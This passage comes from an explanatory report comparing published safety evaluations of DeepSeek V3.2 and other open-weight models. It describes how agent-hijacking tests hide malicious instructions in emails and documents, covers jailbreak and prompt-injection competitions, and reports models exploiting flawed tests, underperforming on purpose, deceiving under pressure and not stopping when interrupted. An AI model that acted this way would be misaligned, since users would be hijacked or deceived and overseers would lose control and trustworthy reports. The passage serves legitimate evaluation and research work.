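CAISI tested security again in July 2026, when it examined GLM-5.2 and compared it with other models, including DeepSeek's V4. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the hijacking test in more detail than most such reports.

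The model works as an assistant in a simulated office, with tools for handling email, a calendar and documents. CAISI hides malicious instructions in one of those three places and tries to get the model to carry out one of four tasks for the attacker, which makes twelve combinations. For each combination, CAISI tries 31 publicly available attacks on a development set of scenarios, then uses only the one that works best against that model on a separate test set. The attack success rate is calculated over test scenarios, not attempts.

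The two sets are necessary because the best result among 31 attacks is partly due to luck. Suppose every attack has a true success rate of 10% and CAISI tries each one on 20 scenarios. There is about a 75% chance that at least one attack will succeed five or more times, giving it a measured success rate of at least 25%. On new scenarios, the same attack would succeed only about 10% of the time. Choosing a separate attack for each model also makes the comparison fairer, since the attack that works best on one model may not work on another.

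None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, and CAISI judged it probably more robust than the other open-weight models, including V4. Because developers can train models against public attacks, CAISI also ran an automated attacker that generates new attacks and adapts them to the model. This second test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, with five independent runs. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US models.

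CAISI tested refusals with 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, first alone and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on the model. It also scored how much relevant detail each answer contained, because a jailbroken model may agree to help but produce nothing useful. The jailbreaks often reduced the detail in GLM-5.2's answers. This is a reason for some caution about the 94% figure from 2025, which counts the requests R1-0528 responded to, whether or not the responses were useful.

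The other Chinese models tested, including V4, answered sensitive biology questions more often than GLM-5.2, which answered much more often than the US models. CAISI scored whether the models complied and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test does not measure how dangerous the answers were.

Whether GLM-5.2 refused depended heavily on how the request was worded. It refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused CAISI's ten tasks that involved building working exploits with no stated bad purpose. An evaluation of V3.2 that used only openly malicious requests could miss a similar difference.

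GLM-5.2 resisted every public attack, even though Z.ai released its weights just as DeepSeek does. This also weakens the idea that agents built on Chinese open-weight models are bound to be easy to hijack. Open release alone does not explain why R1-0528 was so vulnerable in 2025.

CAISI's next two assessments of Chinese models dealt with hacking, and neither covered a DeepSeek model. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot AI's model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. CAISI published an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on 17 September 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that CAISI found it the most cyber-capable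 open-weight model. They work at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and in their own simulated tests simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

### Objections to the tests

The US government presented the 2025 evaluation as a contest. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it a study of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." The office that did the testing also has a stake in the outcome. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its tasks include working to ensure US dominance of international standards. This criticism applies most to the political part of the evaluation, because CAISSI counted only one government's misleading narratives and would not have marked down a model for uncritically repeating American official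 claims.

The press release's framing is a good reason to read the numbers separately from it, but it does not mean the numbers are wrong. CAISI has since published findings favorable to Chinese companies, including V4 Pro's low costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted to make Chinese models look bad.

A more serious problem is that outsiders can't repeat much of the work. The hijacking test and both sets of safeguard questions are private, as is PortBench, where V4 Pro did badly. Keeping the questions private stops developers from training on them, and publishing the biology questions could be dangerous. But readers have to trust that CAISI chose reasonable questions and graded the answers properly. CAISI checks its set-up by reproducing a developer's score on a public benchmark, as it did for V4 Pro on GPQA-Diamond. This makes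 it unlikely that the model was installed incorrectly, but it doesn't check the private questions.

The choice of American models also affects the 2025 comparison. Three of the four were closed, and the 8% is a combined figure for the US reference models. A comparison with gpt-oss alone would have been the most informative, because OpenAI releases that model's weights, as DeepSeek does for V3.1. The choice affects the capability results too. On SWE-Bench Verified, V3.1 beat gpt-oss by 54.8% to 42.6% but clearly lost to GPT-5 and Opus 4.

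The main objection to the safety results is that CAISI tested the US and Chinese models under different conditions. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, it tested the US models as the public gets them, through their developers' services with system-level filters on, but ran V4 and the other Chinese models directly from their weights with no filters added. It turned the US filters off for the capability tests. Some of the difference in refusals may therefore come from the filters and not from how the companies trained their models. CAISI warns that tests through DeepSeek's API might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. In its own evaluation of R1, DeepSeek rated the service as safer than the model alone, which supports this warning.

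This comparison is a fair way to find out what a malicious user can get, because anyone can download the bare weights. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. But the comparison is a poor way to find out which company trains its models better to refuse. For that, CAISI would have to switch the American filters off in the safeguard tests too, or put comparable filters on V4.

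CAISI tested the bare weights for misuse by trying to get around the refusals DeepSeek had trained into its models, using prompts alone. Anyone with the weights can also remove those refusals, so CAISI treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse an open model. Hijacking is different because the person running the model is the victim and wants it to be secure. A business that uses DeepSeek's weights can add its own filters and warnings, and CAISI's hijacking figures show the risk it would run without them.

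## Independent jailbreak and misuse tests of V3.2

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of V3.2 by researchers outside government. It covers 22 models, including V3.2 and Speciale, and its tests range from plainly harmful requests to scenarios about self-replication. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded most of the answers. Most of the team work at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance or the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Beijing city agencies helped fund the project.

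The table shows the percentage of answers that counted as unsafe. For comparison, it includes Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small closed model from Anthropic.

| Test | V3.2 | Speciale | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful requests | 0.33 | 11.67 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| The same requests with jailbreaks | 9.60 | 45.33 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
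| Risky science questions | 23.94 | 23.89 | 26.69 | 24.77 |
| Risky science questions with jailbreaks | 21.80 | 55.33 | 6.17 | 1.64 |
| Help with mass harm | 94.44 | 90.56 | 55.00 | 18.33 |
| Deception | 62.75 | 54.55 | 27.00 | 4.05 |
| Self-replication scenarios | 83.33 | 10.00 | 13.79 | 33.33 |

### Plainly harmful requests

V3.2 refuses almost all openly harmful requests. The test covered six categories, such as privacy, hate and illegal activity. Scores in each category move in steps of two percentage points, which implies 50 requests per category, or 300 in total. On that count, V3.2 answered one request unsafely and Speciale answered 35. The test included no harmless requests for comparison, unlike Reflection's tests of Beam.

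V3.2 evidently learned to refuse at some stage of its training, unless a filter produced some of the refusals. Tong and colleagues do not specify in their set-up description whether V3.2's thinking mode was on, or whether they used DeepSeek's API or the downloaded weights. DeepSeek planned to close Speciale's API in mid-December 2025, before some of the other models in the test existed, so Speciale may have been run from downloaded weights. If V3.2 ran behind DeepSeek's filters and Speciale did not, that would explain some of the gap between their results.

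Training probably explains most of the difference in safety between V3.2 and Speciale. Speciale, which DeepSeek trained only on reasoning data, still answered 88% of the harmful requests safely. Tong and colleagues suggest that specialising in reasoning uses up capacity that a model needs for safety. A simpler explanation is that Speciale missed the alignment data that V3.2 received. The two models are the same size and differ in their training data, so comparing them can't separate these explanations. A better test would add the alignment data to Speciale's training and check whether its refusals stayed weak.

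### Jailbreaks

The team then combined each of the 300 requests with five publicly available jailbreaks, making 1,500 attempts on each model. V3.2 gave unsafe answers to 144 and Speciale to 680. V3.2 ranked 13th of the 18 models in this part of the test, and Speciale last. Kimi K2.5 also has open weights but gave unsafe answers less than 1% of the time, so open release doesn't explain V3.2's result.

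An attacker with five jailbreaks can try all of them on each request, so the 9.6% average doesn't show how many of the 300 requests such an attacker could get answered. V3.2's 144 failures could involve anywhere from 29 different requests (just under 10%) to 144 (48%). If the researchers had reported only the jailbreak that worked best on V3.2, as CAISI did in its 2026 tests, the rate would have been between 9.6% and 48%.

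Public jailbreaks are also fairly weak attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7 gave fewer unsafe answers with the jailbreaks than without them, perhaps because the jailbreaks looked suspicious.

V3.2 did worse in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which used it to plan the actions of an agent, such as a robot, in a physical setting. Two of the five attacks repeatedly revised the malicious instruction to suit the model. On average, 41.91% of malicious instructions led to the harmful outcome, slightly less than GPT-4o's 47.74%. The best added guardrail cut V3.2's rate to 15.07%.

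### Biological, chemical and cyber harm

V3.2 gave unsafe answers to 94% of requests related to mass harm, such as help with biological or chemical weapons. This was the highest rate of the 22 models, with Speciale second. Yet the plainly harmful requests also included some about weapons, and V3.2 answered none of those unsafely. The results probably differ because the two sets of prompts differ in how openly they state a harmful purpose. The mass-harm set draws partly on Fortress, a collection of adversarial prompts about national security risks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's refusals also depended heavily on wording.

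As with CAISI's biology questions, these answers may not have given anyone real help, because an answer graded as unsafe can still be wrong.

The science questions without jailbreaks are even harder to interpret. Thirteen models from seven developers all scored between 23% and 30%, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which almost never gave an unsafe answer once jailbreaks were added. The scores are probably this similar because of the questions or the grader. In pharmacy, the grader marked more than half of every model's answers as unsafe, perhaps because many drug questions have legitimate uses. The jailbroken versions distinguish the models better. V3.2's rate was 24.3% in biology and 19.4% in chemistry, compared with 60.6% and 51.3% for Speciale.

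V3.2 gave unsafe answers to 7.2% of the jailbroken requests in the category that includes hacking, but there is no known test of how well it can hack. For the February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the Shanghai AI Laboratory expanded its simulated attacks to 32 environments and tested 13 models, including Kimi K2, GLM-4.7 and two versions of Qwen3. It tested no DeepSeek model, although V3.2 was available before its 31 January cutoff. V3.2's hacking ability also can't be estimated from CAISI's results for V3.1 and V4 Pro, because the published scores come from different sets of challenges.

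### Agent hijacking

There is no known hijacking test of V3.2. The closest evidence is on V3.1, from a public competition run by Gray Swan, one of the firms that tested Beam. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The competition tested V3.1 with its thinking mode off, and Gray Swan asked providers to turn off any filters they normally add.

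In each scenario, an agent was partway through a job for a user, such as checking email, and the participant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read. The participant had to make the agent take a particular harmful action, usually with no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model graded the reply.

Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, with V3.1 somewhere between them. Even so, participants hijacked V3.1 at least once in all 29 scenarios it faced. (It skipped eight others because it cannot read images.)

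A low success rate and a break in every scenario are compatible because participants made so many attempts, on average more than 500 per model in each scenario. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With a 1% success rate and 500 attempts, this is $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or about 99.3%.

Not every model failed in every scenario. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, or some 324 in each. If its 0.5% attack success rate had applied equally to all of them, participants should have broken it in about 30 scenarios. They did so in only 13, so its weaknesses were concentrated in certain scenarios. Participants broke V3.1 in every scenario, usually more than once. Gray Swan saved up to nine successful attacks for each model and scenario, and its collection has 253 against V3.1, an average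 of at least seven per scenario.

Real attackers would usually have a harder time, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The companies involved also had an interest in the results. Anthropic proposed the competition, and its models did best. Gray Swan hid the models' names from participants, which should have limited any bias in which models they attacked.

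The competition gives little reason to expect V3.2 to be safer than V3.1 just because it is more capable. Across the 13 models, the link between science scores and resistance to hijacking was weak and not statistically significant. Training seemed to matter more, and DeepSeek changed its training for V3.2. Thinking may help a little. When Gray Swan reran its saved attacks, they worked on Kimi K2 35% of the time with thinking off and 30% with it on. Attackers might not need to develop attacks specifically for V3.2, because attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked at least 44% of the time on every other model tested.

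### Misbehaviour without being asked

The clearest test of unprompted misbehaviour in Tong and colleagues' benchmark gives models programming tasks that they can pass only by exploiting flaws in the tasks' tests. V3.2 did this 0.65% of the time and Speciale 1.94%. No model reached 2%, so the results are of little use for comparing DeepSeek's models with others.

Several other tests prompt the behaviour they are meant to detect. In a test of deliberate underperformance, the model's instructions say that the user is on a free plan and should get worse service. Speciale underperformed in 65% of cases and V3.2 in 15%, but in those cases they were following the operator's instructions.

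V3.2's deception score is more worrying, as only GLM-4.7 did worse. The score draws partly on MASK, a test that compares what a model says under pressure to lie with what it says without that pressure. Such dishonesty was already common before V3.2. Concordia AI used MASK in a monitoring report covering 15 developers, including DeepSeek, in the third quarter of 2025. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, only four models scored above 80 for honesty and 30% scored below 50. That quarter ended the day after V3.2-Exp came out, so the report is at best evidence about earlier DeepSeek models.

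The results on loss of control conflict. In written scenarios about seeking power or resisting control, V3.2 gave unsafe answers half the time and Speciale 7% of the time. In a test of whether models stop when a person interrupts a long task, V3.2 failed 33% of the time and Speciale failed every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a failure rate of 0% on the first test and 100% on the second. The two tests therefore probably don't both measure a stable tendency to resist control. The self-replication scores also come from written scenarios, so V3.2's 83% does not mean it tried to copy itself.

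### Why the studies disagree

V3.2's failure rate was 0.33% in one test and 94.44% in another, although the same team ran both and used the same kind of grader. The tests differed mainly in their prompts. Results also varied between two studies of robot tasks. Tong and colleagues wrote 3,403 scenarios with unsafe instructions for robots, and V3.2 complied with 58.68% of them. The rate was lower, at 41.91%, in the other study, which used jailbreaks but counted only cases in which the harmful outcome occurred. Claude Haiku 4.5, among the safest models on written requests, had the worst score on Tong and colleagues' scenarios, at 69.41%.

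Attack success rates also depend on how a test defines success. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) tested hijacking in DeepSeek's open-source agent software, not V3.2 in particular. Attacks fully succeeded 35.7% of the time when they only had to change the agent's output, but 2.5% of the time when they had to make the agent take an action with a tool. Either figure could fairly be reported as the hijacking rate.

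The same model can have different attack success rates depending on which attempts are counted. Participants in the Gray Swan competition could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging. The competition's 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions.

The tests also differ in their graders and hosting. A program can reliably check whether an agent sent a particular email, whereas GPT-4o has to judge whether a piece of text is dangerous. Gray Swan switched providers' filters off, while CAISI left American providers' filters on when it tested safeguards. So CAISI's 94% for R1-0528 and the 9.6% for V3.2 can't show how much DeepSeek's models improved. Measuring that would require testing both models with the same prompts, grader and hosting.

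### Questions without a test

Several important questions about V3.2 appear to have no published answer:

- Whether V3.2-Exp refuses harmful requests, with or without a jailbreak.
- How often attackers can hijack an agent running on V3.2. One column in Tong and colleagues' results looks relevant, but it comes from a test that uses images, which V3.2 cannot read, so it is unclear what its score of 49.1% measures.
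- Whether V3.2 or Speciale gives a novice correct, usable help with a biological or chemical weapon.
- How well either model can carry out a cyberattack.
- Whether V3.2 deceives people or resists shutdown while doing real work with tools, when nothing in its instructions encourages it to.
- What either model can do after someone has removed its refusals by fine-tuning. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* calls the guardrails on open-weight models "trivial to remove", so this may matter more than any jailbreak result.

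Some of these tests may exist. Researchers evaluating later models, such as Kimi K2.5, may have used V3.2 for comparison. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that Concordia AI launched a second version of its monitoring platform in July 2026. That version may cover more DeepSeek models than the first.
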